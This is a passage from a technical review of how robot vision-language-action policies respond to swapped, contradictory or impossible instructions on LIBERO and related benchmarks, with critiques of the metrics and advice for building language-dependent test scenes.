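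A new destination might be especially hard for two other reasons. First, a Spatial instruction specifies which bowl to pick up, for example the one next to the cookie box, before it gives the plate as the destination. Changing "plate" to "stove" leaves the rest as it was in training, so a policy that uses the sentence as a label could easily treat it as the old one, whereas a request to open a drawer replaces the whole sentence. Second, the middle drawer, which π0.5 opened most often, is also the one opened in a Goal task, with nearly the same instruction.

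The other reason is timing. When only the destination changes, the robot still has to pick up the usual bowl first. Once it holds the bowl, the camera images look much like those in the demonstrations, which all continue to the plate, so the policy must depart from a familiar sequence halfway through.

A tester could separate these explanations by giving Goal's shorter instruction, "put the bowl on the stove", in a Spatial scene. If success rises, the wording was part of the problem. Starting some episodes with the bowl already in the gripper would show whether the familiar first half of the task matters.

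### Swaps on real arms

Jiang and colleagues found nearly the same preference in their six real scenes, which contained the same six objects in different layouts, as in simulation. The percentages for π0.5 are consistent with 120 attempts, in which it went to the original object 97 times and the requested one 13 times. It picked up the original object in 89 of those 97 attempts and the requested one in 7 of the 13, so skill may have mattered more here than in LIBERO, although 13 attempts are too few to say how much.

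Fang and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm show how much the type of swap matters. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two alternative tasks, then ran every instruction ten times.

One scene held cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape and need the same grasp. The 20 demonstrations showed the Coke. When asked for one of the other two, the arm went to the correct can in 19 of 20 trials. Another scene held three identical cups, with the middle one as the usual target. When asked for the left or right cup, the arm still went to the middle one in 15 of 20 trials, and it picked up the cup in all 15. π0.5 distinguished the names of the drinks far better than left from right.

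A third scene shows why it is useful to record which object the arm approached. The scene contained a roll of tape (the usual target), a mustard bottle and a can of Pringles. When asked for the mustard or Pringles, the arm picked up the requested object in five of 20 trials, about the same as its four in 20 with the left and right cups. But it approached the requested object in 14 of those 20 trials, compared with five of 20 for the cups. Most of the failures with the cups therefore happened because the arm chose the wrong one, while most of those with the mustard and Pringles happened because it mishandled the correct object.

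In tasks with several steps, a swapped instruction can also reorder the steps or leave one out. The usual task in one scene was to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction reversed the order, π0.5 often placed the apple first anyway. When the instruction was to place only the apple, π0.5 often added the banana too. Ending the episode as soon as the apple reaches the tray would miss this second error, so a test of whether the robot stops has to run past that point.

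### One policy in two kinds of scene

If OpenVLA-OFT ignores instructions in the Object suite, it might ignore them everywhere. Xie and Alanwar, at the Technical University of Munich, tested this by running the same swap on Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, and on Object, where the layout also identifies it. Their method comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. Researchers in that field present two conflicting cues and infer from the response how much each cue influenced it.

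For each scene, they restored a starting state from one task and gave the robot the instruction for another. An episode ended when the robot completed any of the suite's tasks, and they recorded which one. There were nine possible swaps per scene in the Goal suite and five in the Object suite. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, including those with damaged instructions and blurred images, and 5,400 with π0.5.

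On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 97% of episodes. On Object, it completed the requested task in 0–1% and the original task in 97–100%. These figures come from versions trained on one suite each, but separate training does not explain the gap, because a single version trained on all four suites completed the requested task in 98% of episodes on Goal and 0% on Object. The same network could therefore use an instruction to select a task, but whether it did depended on the scene.

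The 97% is less impressive than it may sound because Goal's demonstrations cover all ten tasks in its single scene. Swapping the instruction gives the policy another task it was trained on, so the test is much like the ordinary benchmark. A policy that used each sentence as a label would also pass. The result is most useful as a positive control, because it shows that the procedure detects a change of task when one occurs.

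π0.5 completed the requested task in 97% of Goal episodes too, but on Object it did so in only 28%. It completed the original task in 30% and neither in 42%, with a similar split in every scene. OpenVLA-OFT behaved as if the new instruction were absent, whereas for π0.5 the conflict between words and layout often meant that no task got done. Xie and Alanwar attribute the contrast to the policies' training recipes. The two also differ in design, so their comparison cannot isolate the cause.

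They then altered the swapped instructions to see how much text the policies needed on Goal. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 97% of episodes with a paraphrase, 74% with only the content words and 67% with 30% of the words deleted. π0.5 completed it in 96%, 82% and 77%. With gibberish or no text, both policies completed it in between 7% and 13% of episodes.

Those last successes were accidental. Given an unreadable instruction, each policy did one default task, and it passed only when the tester had requested that task. For OpenVLA-OFT, the default was turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. The score near 10% therefore came from repeating the default task, not from choosing tasks at random.

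When the instruction was unreadable but the layout identified the task, π0.5 still completed 62–72% of Object episodes and 76–79% of Spatial episodes, while OpenVLA-OFT completed nearly every Object episode. So π0.5 was more likely than OpenVLA-OFT to depart from the usual task when asked, but also more likely to fail when the text made no sense.

Blurring the camera images did not make OpenVLA-OFT rely more on language. On Goal, the strongest blur cut completion of the requested task from 97% to 11%, and performance fell in the same proportion for every version of the instruction. The robot needs clear images to move accurately even when the instruction specifies the task, so blur affects both the choice of task and its execution. This makes blur a bad way to measure how much a policy relies on images versus language.

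Xie and Alanwar ran related tests on six vision-language models, which answer questions about images and do not control robots. In one test, the image and a sentence gave slightly different positions for a marker on a ruler. All six models gave the image more weight when it was the more reliable cue, though less than an ideal observer would. Between 39% and 78% of answers copied the middle of the range stated in the sentence. Because these models leaned towards the text, robot policies may come to ignore instructions during robot training, and not because of the kind of model they start with. However, none of the six is the base model of OpenVLA-OFT or π0.5.

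The contrast between Goal and Object fits the idea that a policy learns to use language when the scene alone does not determine the task, but this is still a correlation across a few suites. The experiment with coloured squares could not settle the cause, because the policy never learned what the squares meant. With an unreadable instruction, it completed the task indicated by the square in only 7–8% of episodes, against 3–6% for a policy trained without squares. It is still unknown how a policy behaves when it learns both a visual cue and the instruction.

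### Why a policy fails a swap

A policy may fail because the scene determines its choice, because it lacks the skill for the new task, or because it has never seen the requested object and destination together. These causes lead to different behaviour, and more than one can apply.

| Explanation | What the robot would tend to do | A control that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The scene determines the task | Complete the original task competently | Give the same policy a scene in which it has learned several tasks |
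| The policy lacks the skill | Go for the requested object and fail | Request only tasks that it performs well in other scenes |
| The combination is new | Get one part right, such as the object but not the destination | Compare new combinations with learned ones in the same scene |

The evidence for the first explanation is strongest for OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite. It had learned every requested item with the same basket and the same sentence, yet it still completed the usual task almost every time. On the Goal suite, it switched tasks when asked. As explanations, a general lack of skill, an unfamiliar combination and a complete inability to use instructions each conflict with at least one of these results.

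Good performance on a task in another scene does not fully establish that a policy can do it in this one, because the object may be in a different place. Fei and colleagues found that several policies coped well with extra objects on the table but succeeded much less often when the target itself moved. A policy might therefore be able to pick up the milk only where it stands in the milk scene. Removing the usual object, as Fang and colleagues did, tests whether the policy can handle the alternative in its current position. Using a scripted controller does not test this, because it shows only that the robot's body can make the movement.

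Unfamiliar combinations cause failures even in a scene where the instruction matters. In Goal, Hou and Zhao's π0.5 had a success rate of 97.0% on the ten original tasks but only 30.0% on nine new ones. It clearly used instructions to choose among the tasks it had learned there, so failing a new task does not mean it ignored the instruction. It may have treated each sentence as a label for a learned task, or interpreted the new request correctly but been unable to carry it out. Recording which object the robot grasped first and where it put that object would help distinguish these explanations.

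A tester who wants to isolate the effect of the scene should therefore start with swaps like those in Object, where the policy has learned the exact instruction elsewhere. Swaps that involve new combinations or unfamiliar objects should be scored separately, because they also test whether the policy can generalise. LIBERO-CF's average and *LangGap*'s overall figure of 21.4% for π0.5 both mix the effect of the scene with the policy's ability to generalise.

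Even a well-controlled swap cannot show whether a policy fails to register the new words or registers them but acts on the scene anyway. Jiang and colleagues could still read the name of the requested object from the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, so at least those two policies had not lost that information.

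## Giving an instruction that cannot be carried out

In a swap test, the robot can always carry out the new instruction. A tester can also give an instruction that is impossible in the scene, such as asking for a white bowl when the only bowl is black, and count how often the robot performs the original task anyway. This test is easy to set up because the scene and the success check stay the same and nobody has to show that the arm can make a new movement. But the results are harder to interpret because it is often unclear what the robot should do.

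### ICBench and the Linguistic Grounding Score

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, built a benchmark of such commands called ICBench. They took the 30 tasks in LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Goal suites and altered each instruction in four ways:

- V1 gives the object a false attribute, so "pick up the black bowl" becomes "pick up the white bowl".
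- V2 gives the destination a false attribute, so the plate becomes "the black plate".
- V3 does both.
- V4 replaces the spatial relation with an impossible one, so the wine bottle goes under the cabinet instead of on it.

They ran three policies 50 times on every version of every task, which makes 500 episodes for each percentage below. Their Linguistic Grounding Score (LGS) is

$$\text{LGS} = \text{SR}(\text{valid}) - \text{SR}(\text{contradictory}),$$

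where SR is the share of episodes that complete the original task. OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.0% of Goal episodes with the valid instruction and 97.8% with a false object attribute, so its score is 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues expect a policy that uses the instruction's meaning to fail under contradiction, and they read a score near zero as a sign that the policy ignores language. Each cell gives the success rate in percent, then the LGS.

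| Suite | Policy | Valid | V1, object attribute | V2, destination attribute | V3, both attributes | V4, spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | π0 | 96.8 | 90.4 / 6.4 | 96.2 / 0.6 | 89.8 / 7.0 | 92.4 / 4.4 |
| Spatial | π0.5 | 97.4 | 96.2 / 1.2 | 97.8 / −0.4 | 96.4 / 1.0 | 97.6 / −0.2 |
| Spatial | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 97.8 / −0.2 | 96.4 / 1.2 | 96.2 / 1.4 | 92.4 / 5.2 |
| Object | π0 | 98.8 | 93.8 / 5.0 | 90.2 / 8.6 | 98.2 / 0.6 | 91.6 / 7.2 |
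| Object | π0.5 | 98.4 | 96.2 / 2.2 | 90.4 / 8.0 | 96.4 / 2.0 | 88.2 / 10.2 |
| Object | OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4 | 97.8 / 0.6 | 96.2 / 2.2 | 99.8 / −1.4 | 99.6 / −1.2 |
| Goal | π0 | 95.8 | 90.2 / 5.6 | 84.4 / 11.4 | 88.2 / 7.6 | 76.4 / 19.4 |
| Goal | π0.5 | 97.6 | 93.8 / 3.8 | 90.4 / 7.2 | 94.2 / 3.4 | 93.6 / 4.0 |
| Goal | OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0 | 97.8 / 0.2 | 98.2 / −0.2 | 98.4 / −0.4 | 90.2 / 7.8 |

The scores average 7.0 points for π0, 3.5 for π0.5 and 1.3 for OpenVLA-OFT. When success rates are near 98%, chance alone can produce a difference of almost two points.

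### Why a score near zero does not show that language is ignored

Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completes only about 10% of Goal episodes, but a false adjective in the instruction lowers its success rate by just 0.2 points. "Put the white bowl on the stove" still contains "bowl" and "stove", and only one of Goal's ten instructions contains both. Those two words are enough to identify the task, and a person choosing from the same ten tasks would also pick it.

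On Object, OpenVLA-OFT's scores are near zero for the opposite reason. It completes the usual task there even without an instruction. The LGS cannot distinguish a policy that needs the instruction but tolerates a wrong word from one that doesn't need it, so a tester should run the blank-instruction test first.

A higher score is ambiguous too. On Object, π0 succeeded in 90.2% of episodes when only the destination had a false attribute, but in 98.2% when the object had one as well. If π0 were responding to the contradiction, a second false attribute should not have raised its success rate. The drops may depend more on the particular wording. To check this, a tester could compare "put the white bowl on the stove" with "put the black bowl on the stove". Goal's original instruction has no adjective for the bowl, so both versions are new to the policy, but only the first is false.

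Another reason to publish every altered instruction is that some commands lack the part a variant changes. "Put the bowl on the stove" has no adjective for V1 to replace, so the tester has to insert one, and "turn on the stove" has no destination for V2 or V4 to change.

### What the robot ought to do

If someone asks for the white bowl and there is only a black one, a cooperative person might hand over the black bowl, ask whether it will do, or say that there is no white bowl. ICBench counts handing over the black bowl as an error, but it is a sensible response if the speaker misremembered the colour. Other impossible commands are harder to interpret charitably.

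| Problem with the command | Example | Reasonable responses | Clear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong adjective | The white bowl, when the only bowl is black | Hand over the black bowl, ask or decline | Fetching something else |
| Absent object | The ketchup, when there is none | Look for it, ask or report that it is missing | Delivering the wine |
| Impossible relation | The bottle under a cabinet that has no space beneath it | Ask or decline | Putting the bottle on top |
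| Impossible action | "Eat the cream cheese" | Ask or decline | Completing some other task |

By this standard, V4 is the most informative part of ICBench. Putting the bottle on top of the cabinet is clearly not what the user asked for, yet π0.5 completed 93.6% of Goal episodes under V4 and OpenVLA-OFT 90.2%. These results support the conclusion that changing the preposition rarely changed what the arm did, but they don't show that the policies ignored "bottle" and "cabinet".

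An object that is out of view may still be nearby. *VLN-NF* (2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate by written directions, requires the robot to explore the region the user named before it reports that the target is missing. When the researchers simply added a "not found" action to an existing navigation model, the model could give up too early. An arm that opens a drawer to look for the ketchup is also doing something useful, so the tester should decide beforehand whether searching counts as a correct response.

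### Reaching for things that are not there

Zhou and colleagues changed the scene but kept the instruction the same. In one demonstration, they removed the salad dressing, and the gripper closed on nothing. In the other, they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, and the arm grasped the soup. Grasping the soup could be an attempt at a substitute, but this wouldn't explain why the gripper closed on nothing. The policy apparently moved to a remembered position without checking what was there. They don't report how often either result occurred.

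This policy would get a perfect result on the LGS, because no robot can complete the original task with the dressing gone, and success under contradiction is therefore zero whatever the arm does. So after removing an object, the tester has to record where the gripper goes.

Checking only whether the robot completed the original task also misses cases where it completed a different one. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked every episode for all ten Goal tasks and recorded whether the gripper touched anything and how far the arm moved. They gave impossible commands such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red" to two versions of GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's own and one that they had trained further. The arm did not hold still in any of the 400 episodes. NVIDIA's version completed one of the scene's tasks in 73.0% of episodes, and the further-trained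 version did so in 61.0%. When the command named absent objects, such as a banana or a refrigerator, the further-trained version completed some task in 63.5% of episodes.

When asked for a different, feasible task, the same two versions completed it in 96.0% and 92.0% of episodes. Changing the instruction could change which task they did, but the arm always moved. Jang and colleagues attribute this movement to the demonstrations, which begin with an instruction and end when the operator has completed it. Some developers also delete the moments when the arm stands still, so the policy is never trained on an example of waiting.

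### Failing is not refusing

A robot that does not complete the original task may have abandoned it or tried and failed. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) distinguished these cases by pairing every impossible command with a valid one from the same starting state. They wrote 1,413 impossible commands for 40 LIBERO tasks, inspected each by hand, and ran eight policies from five starting states. The table shows how often four of the policies completed the original task with the valid command and with the impossible one.

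| Problem with the command | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contradicts itself | 97.5% / 84.5% | 92.1% / 74.5% | 95.0% / 93.8% | 90.2% / 78.8% |
| The object is absent | 98.0% / 79.0% | 92.0% / 66.0% | 96.5% / 76.8% | 93.8% / 78.5% |
| It assumes a false spatial relation | 100.0% / 53.0% | 96.0% / 40.1% | 89.9% / 79.4% | 90.2% / 44.8% |
| It is physically impossible | 97.5% / 68.0% | 92.5% / 49.4% | 96.2% / 59.0% | 94.2% / 50.0% |

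OpenVLA-OFT dropped 19 points when the instruction named an absent object, a far larger drop than ICBench's false adjectives caused. This may be because a noun usually does more than an adjective to identify the task. But the averages mix scenes that make the task clear without the instruction with scenes that don't, so testing this explanation would require the results for each suite.

Hou and colleagues then looked at the pairs in which the policy succeeded with the valid command and failed with the impossible one. For each pair they measured how much closer the gripper came to the original object during each run:

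$$\text{target approach ratio} = \frac{\text{distance closed under the impossible command}}{\text{distance closed under the valid command}},$$

capped at 1. A robot that stays put scores 0. In these failed episodes, the eight policies averaged between 0.59 and 0.74. The size of their movements fell by only 13% to 37%. Many failures therefore happened while the arm was still pursuing the original task, a pattern that Hou and colleagues call Failed Persistence. Individual episodes varied widely, so the label doesn't fit every failure. Approaching the original object is also less damning when only the destination is impossible, because the robot would have to pick that object up first in any case.

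They also report that the paths stayed similar over the first 20 movements, with average scores between 0.65 and 0.85 out of 1. This is weaker evidence because paths about four centimetres apart score 0.65 on their scale, so an arm that stood still could score well if the successful run began slowly.

Hovering is just as hard to interpret. On a real arm, π0 often put a blue cube in a drawer even when the command did not fit the scene. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted its attention to the instruction, π0 hovered or closed its gripper on nothing. They took this as a sign that it had detected that the command did not fit the scene, but a policy disrupted by unfamiliar input might do the same.

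### Training a policy to refuse

Most VLA policies output only movements, so they cannot ask a question or explain a refusal. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained one that can, called Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA). It builds on LLARVA, a model that produces both text and movements. The researchers added two kinds of impossible command to its training data. Some named a plausible but absent object, such as a safe when the scene held a jar, and the correct reply was to ask whether the user meant the jar. Others were absurd, such as opening an elephant, and the correct reply was to say that there was no elephant and stop.

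The test covered nine simulated tasks with 25 episodes each. IVA detected every command with a plausible absent object. Hsieh and colleagues report a detection rate of 97.78% for the absurd commands. However, their results for the nine tasks average 95.6% on those commands, and 97.78% is the average over both kinds. LLARVA detected none, which is unsurprising because its training contained no refusals. On valid commands, IVA succeeded in 42.67% of episodes and LLARVA in 38.67%, a difference well within the margin of error.

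The reported improvement differs between versions of the paper. The preprint's abstract gives gains of 97.56% in detection and 50.78% in successful responses, whereas the abstract Hsieh and colleagues published with the conference version gives 58.89% and 27.89%. The preprint's figures are close to what its task-by-task results imply, but anyone citing the gains should name the version.

The overall score used to compare IVA with LLARVA averages success on valid commands with detection of impossible ones, so it rewards refusing too much. A system that refused everything would score 50%, well above LLARVA's 19.3%. On the task of closing a jar, IVA scored 50% by catching every impossible command and never closing the jar. A test of refusal therefore has to report how often the system turns down valid commands.

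Training on meaningless input does not teach a policy to reject impossible requests. Jang and colleagues trained three versions of GR00T N1.7 to hold still when the instruction was empty, irrelevant or a random string. In 1,800 episodes where the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", none of them completed a task. But when the command named an object that wasn't there, all three moved every time and completed some task in 66% to 70% of episodes, about as often as the version without this training. They had learned to recognise text that didn't look like a command, but not to check whether a command could be carried out in the scene.

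Adding a warning to the prompt didn't reliably help either. When Hou and colleagues told the policies to check a command before acting, π0-FAST's rate of completing the original task under impossible commands fell by 20.8 percentage points, but its success rate on valid commands fell by 38.8.

Vision-language models that plan a robot's actions in words respond much better to such prompts. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six of them 6,069 commands, each paired with a photograph, that called for a refusal or a question. The models held back on 9.2% to 39.0% of the commands, depending on the model. They held back most often when the object was missing (41.3% on average) and least often when several objects fitted the description (2.6%). In a smaller test, explicit rules on when to hold back raised the rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, Google's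 planner for robots. But every command called for holding back, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%.

Such a planner could screen commands before they reach a VLA policy. The tester should then evaluate the planner and the policy together and separately, since a refusal by the planner doesn't show what the policy would have done.

### What to record

Each episode should go into one of these classes, with results reported separately for wrong adjectives, absent objects, impossible relations and impossible actions.

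| Outcome | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines in words, or the arm touches nothing and stays within a small distance of its starting point (Jang and colleagues use 5 cm) |
| Question | The system asks what the user meant and waits for an answer |
| Hovering | The arm moves further than that but touches nothing |
| Substitute action | The robot goes for a different object or completes a different task |
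| Original task, completed | The original success check passes |
| Original task, attempted | The gripper goes for the original object, or the place where it usually stands, and the task stays unfinished |

A motionless arm counts as a refusal only if the same policy, starting from the same state, moves when given a valid command. Otherwise, the software may have failed to pass the instruction to the policy.

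## Building scenes in which only the instruction settles the task

A tester who uses LIBERO's scenes has to work around whatever each scene gives away. The alternative is to build scenes where a policy can't succeed without the instruction. Zhao and colleagues call these text-indispensable and state the requirement formally. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of goals that look plausible in a scene and that the robot could physically achieve, $l$ the instruction, and $g^*$ the goal it asks for. Then

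$$|\mathcal{G}| \ge 2, \qquad g^* \in \mathcal{G}, \qquad \text{only } g^* \text{ matches } l.$$

The first condition excludes scenes with only one sensible action. The last condition excludes ambiguous requests, such as "pick up the mug" when there are two mugs.

The rule applies to each episode separately, so a set of episodes can satisfy it and still be solvable without the instruction. For example, if the mug is the target whenever a mug and a bowl appear together, a policy can learn to always take the mug. Designers therefore also need to request every goal in $\mathcal{G}$ about equally often, which restores the $1/k$ ceiling for a policy that ignores language.

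### From the rule to a scene

1. Choose distractors that differ from the target in the cue under test. To test colour words, put a red mug beside a blue mug. With a red mug and a blue bowl, the word "mug" is enough.
2. Include distractors that fit part of the description, such as a yellow bottle when the instruction asks for the yellow lemon.
3. Check that exactly one object fits the whole description. For InstructMove, a vision-language model labelled the objects, two other models cross-checked the labels, and people settled the disagreements.
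4. Check that the arm can reach and grasp every candidate, including the distractors. Zhao and colleagues ran 100 simulated trial grasps on each object and reviewed or dropped those that often failed.
5. Balance the targets and positions. Each object should serve as target and distractor equally often, and in many places, so that its name doesn't predict where it stands.
6. Hold out some wordings, objects and combinations from training.
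7. Train a vision-only policy on the finished scenes, in case they contain a cue that nobody noticed.

*MESA*'s scenes meet much of this list by pairing familiar objects and destinations in several ways.

### InstructMove

InstructMove has four task families, built from 1,757 simulated household objects. In the category family, the robot must lift the named object from a set of six different kinds. In the attribute family, it chooses among three objects of one kind that differ in colour, size, shape or material. In the spatial family, each scene has two objects of the same kind and a reference object, with instructions such as "pick the cup left of the plate". In the last family, the robot must choose both an object and a destination.

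Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned four policies on 100 demonstrations per task and tested each on 100 new episodes per task. One of the four, Motus, is a world-action model. The category and attribute tests used a two-armed robot, and the other two tests used a single arm. Each table cell gives the share of episodes in which the arm reached the right object and the share in which it lifted that object, with the staged score in brackets.

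| Policy | Category | Attribute | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34% / 4% (0.19) | 44% / 5% (0.24) | 36% / 2% (0.19) |
| π0.5 | 82% / 57% (0.69) | 81% / 62% (0.71) | 46% / 15% (0.30) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76% / 17% (0.47) | 76% / 7% (0.41) | 50% / 1% (0.25) |
| Motus | 41% / 10% (0.26) | 69% / 17% (0.43) | 51% / 2% (0.26) |

An arm that went to one object at random would reach the right one in 17% of category episodes and 33% of attribute episodes, so π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 clearly used the instruction there. In the spatial family, an arm that recognised the kind of object but ignored the relation would be right half the time. No policy did better than 51%, so these results give no evidence that any of them understood "left of" or "behind". The true chance levels may be somewhat higher, because an arm can come close to two objects in one episode.

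On the combined task, π0.5 reached the right object in 88% of episodes, lifted it in 48%, brought it to the right destination in 37% and placed it there in 36%. The other policies lifted the object in at most 7% of episodes, too few to show whether they could have chosen the destination.

Zhao and colleagues also tested objects absent from the training demonstrations. π0.5 reached the right object in 74% of episodes with new examples of familiar kinds, and in 81% with new kinds. A policy that had only memorised a response to each trained name would have had no response for the new kinds, so the 81% is good evidence that π0.5 connected the words to the objects in view. It could draw on its earlier training to make that connection.

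In 15 of the 18 category episodes where π0.5 missed the target, it lifted a distractor that shared an obvious feature with it, such as a yellow lotion bottle instead of the "yellow lemon". If the lemon had been the only yellow object in the scene, a policy that responded only to the word "yellow" would have appeared to understand the full instruction, which is the reason for step 2 above.

The scenes are also useful for training. On a real robot, with at least five similar distractors in each trial, π0.5 reached the right object in 19 of 50 trials after training on 200 real demonstrations, and in 34 of 50 after training on those plus 2,000 simulated ones. It is still unknown whether a policy's rank in the simulated test predicts its rank on real robots.

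### Choosing a target and deciding whether to act

In their most informative experiment, Zhao and colleagues ran π0.5 under five instructions in each of 100 fixed category scenes, which contained new examples of familiar objects.

| Instruction | What counts | Reached | Lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The named object | 74% | 48% |
| Names another visible object | The newly named object | 72% | 53% |
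| Says only "object" | Any object | 100% | 66% |
| Empty | Any object | 100% | 64% |
| Names an absent object | Any object | 99% | 66% |

When the instruction named a different object, π0.5 went to that object about as reliably as it had gone to the first. But it reached for something in nearly every episode with no valid target. The lifting rates in the top two rows can't be compared with the others, because the episodes in those rows could end as soon as the arm lifted the target, while the rest ran to the time limit.

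The two findings fit together if choosing a target and deciding whether to act are separate decisions:

$$p(g \mid o, l) = p(\text{act} \mid o, l)\; p(g \mid \text{act}, o, l).$$

In every demonstration the arm goes on to grasp something, so the first factor is 1 whatever the instruction. Training therefore doesn't penalize a policy for ignoring language when it decides whether to move. It does penalize a policy for ignoring language when it chooses an object, because similar scenes call for different objects. Training on such scenes can thus teach a policy which object to take without teaching it to hold still. GR00T N1.7 showed the same combination in Jang and colleagues' tests.

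It would also help to record which object the arm takes when the named one is absent. The instruction is still guiding the arm if it takes an object that resembles the named one, but not if it takes the same object for every absent name.

Differences in training demonstrations may explain why the 72% is so far from π0.5's results on LIBERO. When Jiang and colleagues named a different item in LIBERO's Object suite, π0.5 made a committed approach to it in only 13% of episodes. The layouts in that suite reveal the target, so a network trained on them may come to rely on the arrangement even if it can connect names to objects. InstructMove's layouts vary and don't reveal the target, so the version trained on them may have come to rely on the names.

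The comparison is not controlled, because the robots, objects and training also differ. A cleaner experiment would train π0.5 twice on InstructMove's objects, once with a fixed target for each layout and once with several, and then run the same swaps on both versions.

### Why several tasks per scene are not enough

LIBERO's Goal suite already satisfies the formal rule, because ten tasks are feasible in the same scene and each instruction fits only one of them. A policy can still pass by treating each instruction as a label to look up. If $k(l)$ assigns a number to each training sentence $l$, a policy $\pi(o, k(l))$ that receives only the observation $o$ and that number can score perfectly on any test made up of training sentences.

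*TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with only 0.2 billion parameters that reads instructions with BERT, a small text encoder, whereas most VLA policies use a large language model. As a control, the researchers built a version that replaces the sentence with a learned vector for each task, which contains no words. This version averaged 96.6% on LIBERO, against 97.6% with sentences and 68.5% without any language input. On Goal, it reached 97.2%, against 98.2% with sentences.

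Xie and colleagues take the one-point gap in the averages as a sign that the meaning of the sentences helps. The gap is weak evidence for this, because with 2,000 episodes per version, the 95% margin on the difference is also about one point, and it doesn't cover variation between training runs. For a tester, the important result is the 96.6%, because it shows that a policy with no access to words can nearly match the best scores on LIBERO. Liu and colleagues had found similar evidence in an early experiment with task labels.

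This means that LIBERO's ordinary score cannot show whether the version with sentences uses them as labels. To find out, a tester has to request a task for which the policy has no stored answer.

### New combinations of learned skills

One way to build such scenes is to recombine tasks. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, created 20 such tasks, called libero-ood. For example, a policy that has learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl, and the bowl on top of the cabinet, must put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. In training, the arm has moved to the cream cheese and to the top of the cabinet, but never from the first to the second. Each policy attempted each task ten times.

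| Policy | Ten tasks based on Goal | Ten tasks based on Spatial | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 32% | 11% | 21% |
| π0-FAST | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| π0 | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1% | 0% | 1% |

All four had scored about 95% on the original suites. Their low scores on new combinations could mean that the movements themselves were too hard, so Li checked this for π0. In the simplest check, Li gave π0 the trained instruction for the first half of the task, then switched partway through to the one for the second half. This raised its success rate from 9% to 69%. Blending the network's internal activity from the two trained tasks, shifting gradually from one to the other, raised it to 83%. π0 could evidently perform both halves, but it usually failed when a new instruction combined them.

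Both methods give π0 extra help by signalling when to move on to the second half. They also don't work for every policy. Switching instructions brought π0-FAST to 35%, UniVLA to 2% and OpenVLA-OFT to 0%, so the low scores of the last two may reflect something other than a failure to combine what they have learned.

### Questions with an answer to work out

Another way to prevent lookup is to leave the target unnamed. In *RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the instruction is a multiple-choice question. Each possible answer belongs to a lettered block on the table, and the robot must put the right block in an answer zone. The simulator reassigns answers to letters and moves the blocks in every episode, and the test questions differ from the training ones. The questions cover simple arithmetic, school word problems and general knowledge, and have four or ten choices.

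Nine policies learned the task from demonstrations and then ran 500 episodes in each of the six suites. The table shows four of the policies. The second column gives the average share of episodes in which the robot grasped any block, and the columns after it give the share in which it succeeded with the correct block.

| Policy | Any block | Arithmetic, 4 / 10 choices | Word problems, 4 / 10 | General knowledge, 4 / 10 |
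|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3% | 10.3% / 3.5% | 20.5% / 7.6% | 16.7% / 8.0% |
| π0 | 98.4% | 13.0% / 5.4% | 25.8% / 6.6% | 18.0% / 7.6% |
| π0.5 | 99.7% | 32.8% / 12.0% | 25.8% / 16.2% | 24.2% / 19.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.1% | 13.8% / 3.4% | 18.4% / 9.2% | 23.4% / 7.4% |

To separate choice from skill, Yu and colleagues divide the rate for the correct block (TSR) by the rate for any block (GSR) and rescale the result for $N$ choices:

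$$\text{nSG} = \frac{\text{TSR}/\text{GSR} - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}.$$

A score of 0 means the robot chose no better than chance, and 1 means it always chose correctly. π0.5 averaged 0.05, the highest of the nine. In three suites it beat chance by more than luck would plausibly explain. But on word problems and general knowledge it beat chance with ten choices and not with four, which is hard to explain if it had any real grasp of the questions.

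Several policies scored well below chance, which is odd. The answers are shuffled each time, so with four choices, a robot that ignored the question should pick the right block a quarter of the time. Clumsy placement could lower the rate, but in the arithmetic suites it explained only 4% of the failures that QwenGR00T, another of the nine, made after a successful grasp. Until someone finds the cause, it is safest to treat a negative score as no evidence of understanding, rather than as evidence that the policy prefers wrong answers.

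The blocks themselves are not the obstacle. With toy cars, playing cards and shoes in their place, π0.5 averaged 21.2% against 21.8% with blocks.

A failure here has more possible causes than one on libero-ood. The policy may be unable to do the sum, read the letters, or connect its answer to a block. Yu and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a policy that writes out its reasoning before it moves. In the arithmetic suites, when this policy grasped a block but still failed, its written reasoning had identified the correct block about 90% of the time. For that policy, most of these failures therefore came after it had solved the problem. A simple control would be to add episodes that just ask for "block C". If a policy fails those too, its score on the questions is weak evidence about its reasoning.

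### When a name stands for a place

A swap test can also fail to rule out lookup. In LIBERO's Object suite, the target stands at the centre of the scene in five tasks and in the top right corner in the other five. Li used "pick up the cream cheese" for all five centre tasks and "pick up the alphabet soup" for all five corner tasks, whatever the real target was. The four policies still completed the original tasks in 86–99% of episodes. When Li moved the targets elsewhere and used the correct names, every policy scored zero. The arm went to the old position and delivered whatever object was there.

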